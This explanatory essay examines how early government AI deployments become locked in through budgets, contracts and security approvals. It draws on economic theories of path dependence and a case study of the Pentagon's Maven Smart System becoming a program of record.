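# Institutional lock-in of early AI deployments, and whether they can be updated or withdrawn

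## How a government buys, funds and approves an AI system

Institutional lock-in occurs when an organisation keeps a system although a better one exists, because the expense and disruption of switching would outweigh the benefit. In government use of artificial intelligence (AI), the concern is with early choices. An agency tries a product, finds it useful and gives it a permanent place in the budget. Staff learn it, security officials approve it, and other software comes to depend on it. If the AI later turns out to have a dangerous fault, or a much better one appears, someone has to repair, replace or remove the existing system. Whether permanent status makes this harder depends on what the government originally committed to. Much of the evidence comes from the US Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025 and has a formal process for making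 trial systems permanent.

### From a trial to a line in the budget

Suppose an office in the Pentagon wants to try out a tool that reads incoming field reports and drafts a daily summary for a military command's planning staff. One company supplies the software in which the staff read and edit the summaries, and another trained the language model that writes them.

Money for a trial comes from the research budget. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), which lists the research spending in the president's request to Congress, has a heading for prototypes, separate from basic research and work on systems already in operation. The Army alone asked for about $2.8 billion under it. To spend such money, the office would probably sign an "other transaction agreement", a contract whose terms officials and the company negotiate from scratch instead of following the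 Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules. The department committed over $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

The headline figure on such an agreement is a poor guide to what the government will spend. In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) gave OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. It legally committed just under $2 million at signing, as Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported. The $200 million was the most the government could pay without changing the agreement. Breaking Defense contrasted the award's schedule of about a year with the usual large computing contract, which runs for many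 years and guarantees only a small percentage of its value. That contrast is now weaker, because the agreement has been extended by a year, to June 2027, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks procurement data. HigherGov lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, one dollar more than before.

If the trial succeeds, the office can buy the tool in quantity. If companies competed for the prototype agreement, the department may give the winner the production work without a second competition, which is the incumbent's first advantage. Nobody knows how often this happens. The department counts production work under other transaction agreements, about $2 billion in fiscal 2024, but GAO found that it does not track the standard contracts that follow prototypes. The department planned to switch to standard contracts to produce ten of the 18 weapon systems that GAO examined, partly because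 these contracts give the government a better view of the company's costs.

Even with a production contract, a tool still depends on whatever money the office can find each year. It gains permanent status by becoming a program of record. The glossary of the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, defines the term in two ways (DAU, 2021). The first is a programme as recorded in the current Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's five-year plan of forces and spending, which takes priority over any conflicting programme documents. The second is a programme that has passed formal initiation, normally at a review called Milestone B. Initiation requires full funding across the years of the plan. These procedures may change, since the department set out to revamp its acquisition system in a November 2025 memorandum, as GAO notes.

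In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered this status for the Maven Smart System, a military software platform from the company Palantir. The status formally gives Maven a dedicated funding line and a place in the five-year plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders on one network.) Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that the designation also signals to the military services that they should take care of training and maintenance, which do not really start until the services see that signal.

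The plan is less firm than its place in the definition suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes it as a projection that the department compiles every year. It divides money among thousands of "program elements", each with its own code. An element can be as narrow as the Navy's F/A-18 squadrons or as broad as the Air Force's long-range strategic planning, so the imagined tool might have its own element or share one with many other things. The Congressional Budget Office's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026) notes that there was no plan for 2026, yet Congress still passed a defence appropriations act for that year.

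The US defence budget cycle typically begins more than two years before the money is spent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Each military service proposes a five-year programme, the defence secretary's staff review it, and the first year's figures go to the White House budget office, usually in December. An AI tool shown to work in December 2026 would therefore miss the fiscal 2028 budget and would normally receive its first planned funding in October 2028, when fiscal 2029 begins.

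Brian Katz argues in *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, that new capabilities rarely receive new money. An older effort usually has to shrink to fund them, and the newcomer competes against sunk costs and contractors already in the budget. Katz works for a defence technology company, which would gain from easier entry. But his argument also implies that a new product, once funded, becomes one of the incumbents that the next newcomer has to push out.

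A system included in the plan still needs money from Congress, which votes on defence funding every year. Budget authority typically covers a single fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), although research and procurement funds stay usable for longer. The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement for 2026 defines a "program, project, and activity" by reference to the detailed budget documents for research and procurement, but as the whole account for operation and maintenance. Congress can therefore easily find and cut a tool that has its own research or procurement line, but it is much harder for it to see one that an office pays for out of operating money.

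Congress is also usually late in approving annual funding. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026) found that the department has spent part of all but 4 of the last 49 fiscal years under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running on temporary funds. These laws normally ban new starts, which are activities that had no funding the year before. In GAO's survey, 36 of 74 acquisition programmes reported effects on their schedules. The ban favours existing programmes, which can continue while a proposed replacement waits if it counts as a new activity. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the current stopgap law, which runs to 11 December 2026, bars the use of defence funds to start new production or raise production rates. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) described another stopgap as the likeliest next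 step, and one senator expected it to last until February or March.

Most civilian agencies in the United States have no counterpart to the five-year defence plan, and they too depend on the yearly vote. According to GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025), the federal government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80 percent of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. Since 2017 the Technology Modernization Fund has offered agencies money to improve, retire or replace old systems if a board recommends their proposals. In the United Kingdom, the Treasury uses a spending review to set separate limits on each department's day-to-day and capital spending several years ahead. Parliament then votes on the money each year and almost always approves what the government requested. Large projects also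 need the Treasury to approve a business case.

### Programme, contract, vendor and model

The imagined tool involves four things that are easy to confuse. The programme is the government's funded commitment to a function, here the daily summary. The contract is a legal agreement with one company, for a set period and up to a spending ceiling. The vendor is that company. The model is the trained component that writes the text, and it may come from a firm with which the government has no contract.

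Each can end while the others continue. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset. GAO reported that the Army later reduced the programme and the award, and by September 2025 was planning a new competition for the next version. The Army still wanted a headset, but another company could now replace Microsoft as the supplier. A vendor can also lose its contracts quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of one week in February 2026, the AI company Anthropic had apparently lost its federal contracts and OpenAI had a new agreement with the Pentagon.

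An AI model, the contract that supplies it and the programme that uses it can end at different times. Anthropic's Claude models entered secure government environments through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services in November 2024, according to R&D World. In that kind of arrangement, the model can be withdrawn while the platform company's contract continues. Vendors also retire old versions of their models and supply newer ones under the same contract, and some programmes close while the model continues to serve other customers.

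### Permission to run

Even after it is funded, a US government system needs an authority to operate, a formal security approval, before it may run on an official network. A senior government official, called the authorizing official, grants this approval. The programme's engineers first describe the system and define its boundary, meaning the hardware, software and connections that the approval will cover. They then choose security controls and put them in place, and assessors test them. The authorizing official reviews the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official can refuse approval, grant it with conditions or an end date, or revoke it later. Because the decision concerns security, an approved tool may still write inaccurate summaries.

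The approval covers a particular system in a particular setting. The imagined tool might need one approval for an unclassified network and another for a secret one, although the second official can accept testing that the first has already reviewed. A rival product would need its own approvals. A substantial change inside the boundary can also require another review, so the time reviews take can delay later repairs. The authorizing official may work outside the office that runs the programme. Feinberg's memorandum on Maven, for instance, moved this role from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, to the Pentagon's research and engineering office, while a separate office under the CDAO took over running the system.

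### The layers of a deployment and four ways to change them

The model is only one layer of what the command uses. The platform is the software around it that handles log-ins, searches, displays and records of use. Data connections bring in the field reports, each with its own format and access rules. Users write prompts, which are standing instructions that fit the summary to the commander's preferences, and build workflows, such as a morning briefing that starts from the tool's draft. The last layer is the trained staff, who know where the tool tends to go wrong and whose former colleagues in report-writing may have moved to other jobs.

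Suppose the summaries turn out to omit casualty figures. The government could take four actions, some of which affect deeper layers than others.

| Action | Meaning | Layers it changes | Knock-on effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Corrects a fault while the same system stays in use | Model or platform, sometimes a data connection | Old prompts may give different results |
| Replacement | Puts another model or product in place while the function continues | Model alone, or model and platform together | Prompts need rewriting and staff retraining; a new platform also needs new data connections |
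| Withdrawal | Ends the use of a model or system, whatever the reason | The model, or every layer if the whole system goes | Staff do the work another way, or it stops |
| Recall | Withdraws the model or system from every user because of a defect or danger | The same layers as a withdrawal, at every site | Each programme that relies on it has to find a substitute |

A patch here might be a retrained model, or a check in the platform that compares each draft with the original reports. In a replacement, the command would keep its platform but connect it to a different company's model. After a withdrawal, the planners would go back to writing summaries by hand, if someone still knows how. Only a recall requires a list of every place where the model runs, including inside other companies' products. The European Union's AI Act uses two of these words more narrowly. Withdrawal means keeping a system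 in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means taking back or disabling one that users already have.

Formal status could make an AI system easier to patch but harder to replace, withdraw or recall. A program of record has maintenance money and staff that a trial lacks, but the same money pays for the training, connections and routines that a replacement would have to rebuild. Withdrawal would remove a function that the services have planned around, and a recall may involve several programs, each with its own budget line and authorizing official. On paper, the status protects a function, and the government remains free to change the vendor and the model that provide it. It is unclear how much of that freedom remains in practice once a product has been in use for some years.

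## What lock-in is and what produces it

A user is locked in when the switching cost keeps it from moving to a better system. This one-off cost includes money, time, new approvals, retraining and the work lost during the change. Long or widespread use alone does not prove lock-in. The imagined command might still be using its summary tool in twenty years because it is the best one available, and the tool might be easy to leave even if every other command uses it too.

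Money already spent does not count towards lock-in. If the command has paid $20 million for the tool, that money is gone whether the tool stays or goes, and an official who cites it as a reason to keep the tool is committing the sunk cost fallacy. What the money bought can still matter, because staff who know the tool get more out of it than they would from an unfamiliar one. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, objects to calling such investments sunk costs because the skills and relationships people build around an existing arrangement continue to bring benefits, and an alternative may need heavy investment before it brings as many.

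A user can be right to stay with an inferior system. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis describe a firm that keeps its old equipment because running it costs less than buying and running the new kind. Lock-in does harm when switching would be worth its full cost but does not happen, often because the people who decide are not the people who suffer from the old system.

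### How a small lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, models buyers who choose in turn between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), opens with the example of an island where cars arrive all at once. Drivers start with no preference for either side of the road, but each side becomes more attractive as more of them choose it. One side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog runs into the road, and soon everyone drives on it.

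In the model itself, buyers do have preferences. A buyer who prefers technology A gets a + r·nA from it and b + r·nB from technology B. Here a and b are what each technology is worth to this buyer when nobody else has it, with a larger than b. The numbers of earlier buyers are nA and nB, and r is the value that each earlier buyer adds. The buyer chooses B, despite preferring A, once

b + r·nB > a + r·nA, which is the same as nB − nA > (a − b)/r.

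With a = 10, b = 6 and r = 0.5, the threshold is (10 − 6)/0.5 = 8. The two technologies are worth the same to this buyer when B is eight adopters ahead, and the buyer chooses B when it is nine ahead.

Suppose a second group has the opposite taste and the same threshold, and buyers from the two groups arrive in random order. As long as neither technology leads by more than eight, each buyer takes their own group's favourite, so the lead moves by one with each purchase, as if decided by a coin toss. Eventually one technology leads by nine, after 81 purchases on average. From then on every buyer chooses the leader, including those whose group prefers the other technology. No earlier buyer switches, because each of Arthur's buyers chooses only once.

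Intervening late costs more than intervening early. When B leads by 10, a buyer who prefers A gains only 1 by choosing B, so a subsidy slightly above 1 would persuade that buyer to choose A. When B leads by 40, the subsidy has to exceed 16.

The winner can also be the worse technology. In a numerical example of Arthur's that Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, the first buyer gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and would overtake A after thirty adoptions. Every buyer takes A because it is better at that moment, so B never reaches thirty adoptions. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, report that simulated lock-ins of this kind usually survive even when the strength of the feedback changes by orders of magnitude. They argue that escape requires a third force besides the market and the technology, such as politics,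 but add that a technology and a political process can also become locked into each other.

A government purchase may have tipped a real market in this way. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* traces the dominance of light-water reactors, which many considered inferior for power stations, largely to the US Navy. The Navy adopted the design early and developed it heavily for submarines, so light water had a long head start when a civilian market appeared. The claim of inferiority is the weak point in such histories, since nobody knows how good the other designs would have become with the same investment.

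Arthur thought the most common real cases were simpler than his model. In these cases, users and equipment adapt to a technology that suits the conditions of its time, and then conditions change. His examples include FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s. An AI model that was a sensible choice in its first year could likewise become outdated but hard to replace.

Arthur's model fits the spread of a tool from one command to the next, since shared formats and staff who move between posts make a widely used tool more valuable to each command that adopts it. It fits less well in two respects. Arthur assumed that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, whereas AI vendors do both. His buyers also choose only once, but an office with an outdated system has to choose again.

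### Is harmful lock-in rare?

Ownership is central to Liebowitz and Margolis's case against Arthur. They accept that past choices constrain present ones, often harmlessly, and that some choices turn out badly because nobody could have known better at the time. But they think errors are rarely "remediable", meaning that somebody could have avoided them, or could still correct them, at a cost below the benefit. An owner who knows their technology is better can subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones.

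Their main example is the home video recorder. Sony's Betamax was almost alone in the US market for nearly two years. The rival VHS format went on sale there in the summer of 1977 with four hours of recording time against Betamax's two. It was outselling Betamax within months, and by mid-1979 it was ahead by more than two to one. Betamax's head start did not protect it from a rival that was better at something buyers cared about. But most of those buyers were buying their first recorder and had no old system to replace, so we can learn little from the case about an organisation that has built years of work around one product.

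Pierson thinks the objection has some force in markets but little in politics. A company with a better product can patent it, raise money and take customers from the old product. Nobody can patent a better way of running a government office, and few offices have a competitor that could take over their work. Political change usually requires many people to act together, which is hard to organise. Laws and policies bind even those who dislike them, and people in power can rewrite the rules in their own favour. Failure is also harder to see in politics, because there is no measure as clear as price.

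He adds that politicians have short time horizons. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to tackle the long-term finances of Social Security, the state pension system, because he saw them as "some other guy's problem". The drawbacks of switching come immediately, while most of the benefits go to whoever holds office later. Politicians may even make an arrangement hard to undo so that their opponents cannot reverse it after the next election.

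Pierson's evidence for persistence is suggestive at best. He cites a count of American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled at least 1 percent of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for five decades or more. The count includes only organisations that grew very large, so it cannot show how long an ordinary one lasts.

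Pierson concedes that governments, unlike markets, can order everyone to change at the same time, as the British government did with the metric system. He considers that an easy case because switching was fairly cheap and the main problem was coordination. A military command structure is well suited to solving coordination problems, so his general argument may overstate the difficulty of changing defence software.

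Whether governments get locked into inferior options is still disputed. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets do, but wrote that less is known outside those markets. Crouch et al. (2002) point out that lock-in theory does not model how people respond when their environment changes, which is a serious gap for AI, where new models appear every few months.

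### When a single buyer should switch

An office that already has a system can decide with one comparison: it should switch if the present value of the gains exceeds the switching cost. Present value is what future money is worth today. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $10 million a year from now is worth $9.52 million today, because that sum would grow to $10 million in the meantime. Suppose a better tool would bring the office gains of $10 million at the end of each of the next five years. In millions of dollars, the present value is

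10/1.05 + 10/1.05² + 10/1.05³ + 10/1.05⁴ + 10/1.05⁵ = 43.3.

If the switch costs $60 million, the office should not make it, even though the new tool would be better in all five years.

Whether the switch is worthwhile depends heavily on how far ahead the office looks. Over eight years the same gains are worth $64.6 million, which justifies the switch. They are worth $18.6 million to an official who expects to leave in two years and counts only those years. The size of the yearly gain matters just as much. At about $13.9 million a year, the gains over five years match the $60 million cost of switching, so rapid progress in AI can end a lock-in by making the old model worse by comparison. It can also tempt the office to wait for next year's model. As Liebowitz and Margolis would expect, a rival vendor can end the lock-in by covering the $16.7 million shortfall in the original five-year case,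 which it might do in return for a long contract.

The office's calculation can leave out safety benefits. Suppose the better tool also makes fewer errors that injure people outside the office, and that this is worth $5 million a year to them. The total gain is then $15 million a year, with a present value of $64.9 million, so the country as a whole would benefit from the switch. But the office's own gains are still worth only $43.3 million, so it refuses to switch.

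Such a refusal meets Liebowitz and Margolis's definition of a remediable error if someone knows about the danger, because their test counts benefits to society as well as to the buyer. They expect such errors to be rare because the people who would gain from a change will pay for it. That expectation is least plausible here, because the people at risk may not know that the tool exists, and they have no practical way to pay a military command to replace it. Their government can act for them by making the office count harm to outsiders or by ordering the switch, but it first has to learn of the danger and put a value on it.

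### Where the switching cost comes from

Pierson, drawing on Arthur, lists four conditions that make a technology more attractive the longer people use it: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from using what others use, and the expectation that others will choose it too. All four can apply to a government AI system. Its security approval is a set-up cost, its users learn by using it, other software connects to it, and a command may choose it because it expects other commands to do the same. In a government office, these conditions and the politics around them produce five main kinds of switching cost.

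| Source | What a switch requires | What the cost mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | A place in the budget for the new system, and money to run both during the change | The programme |
| Approvals | A new authority to operate, or a review of the changed system | The approved combination of platform and model |
| Data and integration | New connections to each data source and to any software that uses the output | The platform |
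| Skills | Retraining, rewritten prompts and a period of slower work | The platform, and to a lesser degree the model |
| Political supporters | Agreement from, or victory over, the officials, contractors and legislators who benefit from the present system | The programme and the vendor |

An office that changes only the model avoids most of these costs, but one that replaces the platform incurs nearly all of them at once.

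Government rules create the funding and approval obstacles to switching products, so a government can reduce them by changing the rules. It could let offices move money between products more freely, or accept security tests that another agency has already done. Integrating a new product and retraining staff takes work under any rules. Withdrawing a product without replacing it avoids that work, but the office must then do the product's tasks by hand.

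### Why the early choices matter

Most of these costs are low during a trial and grow with use, so a bad system is generally easiest to remove early, when its faults may not have appeared yet. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this problem the dilemma of control in 1980. Early on, people can control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

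Rare faults illustrate the dilemma. Suppose the summary tool omits casualty figures once in every 10,000 summaries. A trial of 500 summaries has only about a 5 percent chance of including such an omission. If a hundred commands later adopt the tool and each produces one summary a day, an omission will occur about every hundred days. By then, all hundred will have trained their staff and built their routines around the tool. Some harms do not exist during a trial. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that knowledge is lacking early on because a new technology is still changing and its effects emerge only as people deploy it widely and build it into social and economic life.

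Collingridge called the expense of applying a remedy after a mistaken decision the "control cost". When nobody can estimate this cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they fail, and he recommended keeping alternatives available. He also distinguished the ease of correcting a particular error from the ability to redirect a technology as a whole. For example, each fault in an AI programme could be quick to patch even if there were no realistic way to change supplier.

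Collingridge's warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. A language model shows few of these signs to its buyer, because the vendor has already paid for the training and an office can connect to a different model in far less time than it takes to build a reactor. A platform with dozens of data connections on a secret network is closer to his cases. He also thought that competition between firms or countries could narrow the choice, because rivals try to get ahead on one path and stop exploring others. Genus and Stirling's main complaint is that he never explained how to identify the people a technology affects or give them any influence over decisions. These people are often the outsiders whom a single buyer leaves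 out of its calculation.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that governments will find early AI deployments hard to undo combines these ideas into four premises:

1. Formal status, such as that of a program of record, protects a programme against termination.
2. Systems with this protection last a long time.
3. The protection extends to the particular vendor and model, as well as to the function they perform.
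4. Entrenchment hinders patches, replacement and recall.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all four together only a 41 percent chance. One premise can also fail while others hold. For example, a function could last for decades while the models behind it changed every year, or a product could become entrenched through daily use without any formal status.

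Systems with formal status may survive for another reason. Officials tend to give a permanent budget line to a system that already has satisfied users and powerful backers, and those backers might have kept it running anyway. A fair test would compare systems with similar support, some with formal status and some without. If formal status does protect systems, programs of record should at least seldom lose their funding in the yearly vote.

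People may believe that protected systems last a long time because they look only at the ones that survived. A fifty-year-old computer system that still pays benefits is easier to notice than a project that closed after three years and left little trace. Estimating how long protected systems typically last requires counting the ones that ended too. Some old systems have also survived because they work well, and in those cases age is not evidence of lock-in.

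The claim about vendors and models faces the most direct objection, which is that governments fund functions rather than particular products and can change suppliers, as the Army was prepared to do with its headset. AI vendors also retire their own models, so customers often could not keep one forever even if they wanted to. The claim therefore needs evidence that approvals, prompts and contracts tie an office to one product in practice. The clearest test is when a government tries to remove a model and keep everything around it.

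Entrenchment could make some changes easier. A permanent programme has maintenance money and staff, which help it issue patches quickly, and a record of who uses the system helps it find every copy in a recall. A single order from the top can also reach every office at once, as Pierson's metric example suggests. The premise that entrenchment makes change harder might therefore be true of replacement but not of patches. Comparing how long each kind of change has taken in systems that governments already depend on would test this.

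## What permanent programme status changes: the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is software that puts drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and the positions of American forces on one map. AI models mark possible targets, and a user can choose one, compare the weapons that could reach it and order a strike from the same screen. In March 2026 the Pentagon began making it a program of record. The case is most relevant to the third premise, that permanent status protects a particular vendor as well as the function it performs.

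### From drone footage to a command platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir became the main contractor soon afterwards. The project survived losing a prominent supplier, but it was still an experiment then, and a new contractor presumably had little to rebuild.

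In 2022 the Pentagon divided the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produced the computer-vision models that recognise objects in images, while the CDAO paid for the platform's licences and managed its text-processing functions. Part of Maven may have gained permanent status soon after. Palantir said in a 2024 press release, quoted by DefenseScoop, that Project Maven had become a program of record at NGA in 2023. The Pentagon declined to explain how the 2026 status differs. The earlier status, whatever it covered, did not stop Deputy Secretary Feinberg from taking the platform's administration away from NGA in 2026.

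The platform moved from trial to production in May 2024. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a five-year, $480 million contract covering thousands of users on the Joint Staff and at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. The $480 million was a ceiling, and the government could order what it needed up to that amount. The first order, for software licences, was $153 million, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. Defense Daily's *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System* reported that the Pentagon added $795 million for more licences a year later. That raised the ceiling to $1.275 billion through May 2029.

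Maven's future was not yet secure. In 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, into its research and engineering office. Some analysts feared the move would bury the department's AI work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). A former official quoted by the Potomac Officers Club, which runs events for government contractors, thought a formal review of Maven could strengthen its support or expose it to restructuring and budget trade-offs.

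### What Feinberg ordered

Feinberg's memorandum of 9 March 2026 gave officials almost two dozen tasks to finish by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Heise online's *Palantir*, drawing on Reuters, reported that the CDAO had 30 days to take over Maven from NGA.

| Matter | Before the memo | Under the memo |
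|---|---|---|
| Money | The CDAO pays for licences | A dedicated budget line and a place in the five-year plan |
| Administration | NGA | A program office in the CDAO |
| Security approval | An authorizing official at NGA | An authorizing official in the research and engineering office |
| Purchasing | A Palantir contract with a ceiling near $1.3 billion, ending in May 2029 | An Army agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years |
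| Long-term home | Unsettled | Possibly a new office for joint command and control |

The new purchasing arrangement may be the change that most affects any later switch away from Maven. *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026) describes the August 2025 Army agreement as a merger of 75 contracts into one. Under the old contract, the Pentagon would have needed a new way to buy Maven in 2029, which would have been a natural time to invite competitors. The Army agreement could run until 2035. Its spending ceiling is not a commitment to spend that amount, and officials could still hold a competition sooner, but they no longer have to consider one in 2029.

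The CDAO is now part of the research and engineering office, so one undersecretary, Emil Michael, oversees the people who fund Maven, run it and approve its security. He could have a fault repaired or a component removed without negotiating with another agency. But the official who would have to revoke Maven's approval now works under Michael, as do the people responsible for expanding it. A former senior defence official suspected that the hurried transition had left security flaws, but did not identify any. Feinberg had, however, allowed Michael's office to postpone any task that would interrupt the service to military users.

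Feinberg also asked Michael for a plan to speed up CJADC2, the effort to connect the military's sensors, weapons and commanders. As part of the plan, Michael was to consider putting a single manager in charge of that work and making a CJADC2 program office Maven's "permanent home". If Michael recommended this and Feinberg agreed, Maven could become the software through which the services' other command systems work together.

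### Did the status take effect?

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it met the September deadline. In early August, an official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (DefenseScoop, 2026). On 22 September, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the change as something Feinberg had ordered. *Palantir Technologies* (Prior, 2026), a short article for investors from 8 October, treats the designation as complete but cites no official or document, and may only be repeating the news from March.

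The budget is better evidence of Maven's status. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) traced Maven's funding to the Mission Command Applications programme. The department planned to spend about $103 million on it in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. It then asked for more than $2 billion for 2027 and expects to request over $1.9 billion in each of the next four years, for a five-year total of at least $9.6 billion. Officials attributed the increase to a transition "from rapidly deployed product to program of record". Maven's place in the five-year plan therefore seems to qualify it as a program of record. There is no public information on whether it has also passed formal initiation.

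More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would widen access to Maven. Another $60 million would pay for a browser-based command centre for users with poor connections. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* gives a figure of $2.3 billion, but that includes the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management system. The $1.5 billion for a single year exceeds the ceiling of the contract that was supposed to last until 2029, so the Pentagon would soon have needed a larger agreement anyway.

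Congress has not yet funded the requested increase, which is roughly eightfold, and the department is still running on a stopgap law. Such laws usually ban new starts, but the ban would not have stopped Maven even without Feinberg's memo, because Maven was already funded.

### How far Maven has spread

According to CSIS, Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. In conference remarks reported by Harper, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. He linked the recent growth to the war against Iran. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Both men were promoting the system, and the number of users does not measure how heavily people rely on it.

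Most of this growth came before any permanent status could have taken effect. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command already used Maven when the memo became public. Demand from commanders, and then a war, did more to establish Maven than any budget procedure had.

*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports Stanley's estimate that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Once the Pentagon has shut those down, staff cannot simply return to them if Maven fails. They may not be able to return to manual work either. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that an Army corps using Maven could, with about 20 people, match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had drawn on more than 2,000. Going back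 to the old method would mean finding and training that many people again, probably during a conflict.

The Marine Corps' limited licence for Maven has become a general one. In August 2025 the service gave dozens of units access through a single secret network. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that, under an agreement dated 1 October 2026, every command, including the reserves, can use Maven on any network its members are cleared for. About 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before an August training summit. The service has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports, which needed no particular vendor, with a Maven application that runs on Palantir's software.

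American allies are also buying from Palantir. NATO has used its own version of Maven since 2025. *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Poland agreed in late 2026 to a $300 million deal that will bring the company's software into every branch of its armed forces. Maven's status in the American budget does not bind these governments, but their purchases make Maven more useful to the United States, because commanders can share information more easily with allies on compatible software. This is the feedback in Arthur's model. A rival would have to make its software work with the allies' systems too, or persuade the allies to switch.

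### Four views of what permanence means

Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that Maven now has "as permanent a position as a program can get" in the department. But Congress can still cut its funding in the yearly vote, and a large, clearly labelled budget line is easy to find. Burger also urged scrutiny of the ties between Palantir's leaders and the Trump administration. Such ties help protect a vendor while its allies are in office, but a later administration could hold them against it.

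A former senior defence official was more worried about Maven's place in the military's software. If Palantir made it the platform that all the others depend on, the official said, "That would lock them in for a decade," without explaining the figure. The official supported Feinberg's proposals, including a single manager for CJADC2, because they would make accountability clearer. The warning is therefore more about dependence than budget status. Other systems could come to rely on Maven even if it had no budget line of its own, and a program of record that few other systems used would be fairly easy to replace.

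Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher who pointed out that the services wait for this status before they organise training and maintenance, doubts that Maven needed it to survive. She thinks Maven succeeded because it had very little structure, and that it would have grown less if it had become a program of record earlier. She worries that formal procedures will now "squash the innovation" that made it popular. If she is right about both the training and the procedures, the military will be better trained on a product that improves more slowly. That would make harmful lock-in more likely, because the military would have more reason to leave Maven but would find it harder to do so. It is too early to check her prediction. The number of users doubled during 2026, but the war drove much of that growth and the transition was still under way.

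Feinberg argues that commanders need "stable funding and resourcing" for a system they use in combat. He also promised rigorous testing and clear responsibility for Maven's performance. Northern Command, which defends North America, told DefenseScoop that it welcomed the long-term stability and expected no disruption. Most of the other commands declined to comment or referred questions to the Pentagon. The argument for stable funding is strongest for repairs, since an office that has to search for funds every year may put off testing and maintenance. It is a weaker argument for committing to one supplier, because the Pentagon could fund the function steadily and still let companies compete to provide it.

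The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that the status would solidify the funding for changes already under way. The timing supports her view, since Maven was in every combatant command before the memo and its contract ceiling had already more than doubled. The memo mostly adds arrangements for the future: a plan for about $2 billion a year, a permanent office with an interest in spending it, and a longer agreement with the vendor.

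### A function or Palantir's product?

Formally, the budget line funds a function rather than a particular company's product. Its name, Mission Command Applications, mentions no company, and it covers engineering and cloud computing as well as licences. It also pays for a system that lets other vendors build applications on Maven, and for some of those vendors' work. In principle, officials could spend the same money on a different platform.

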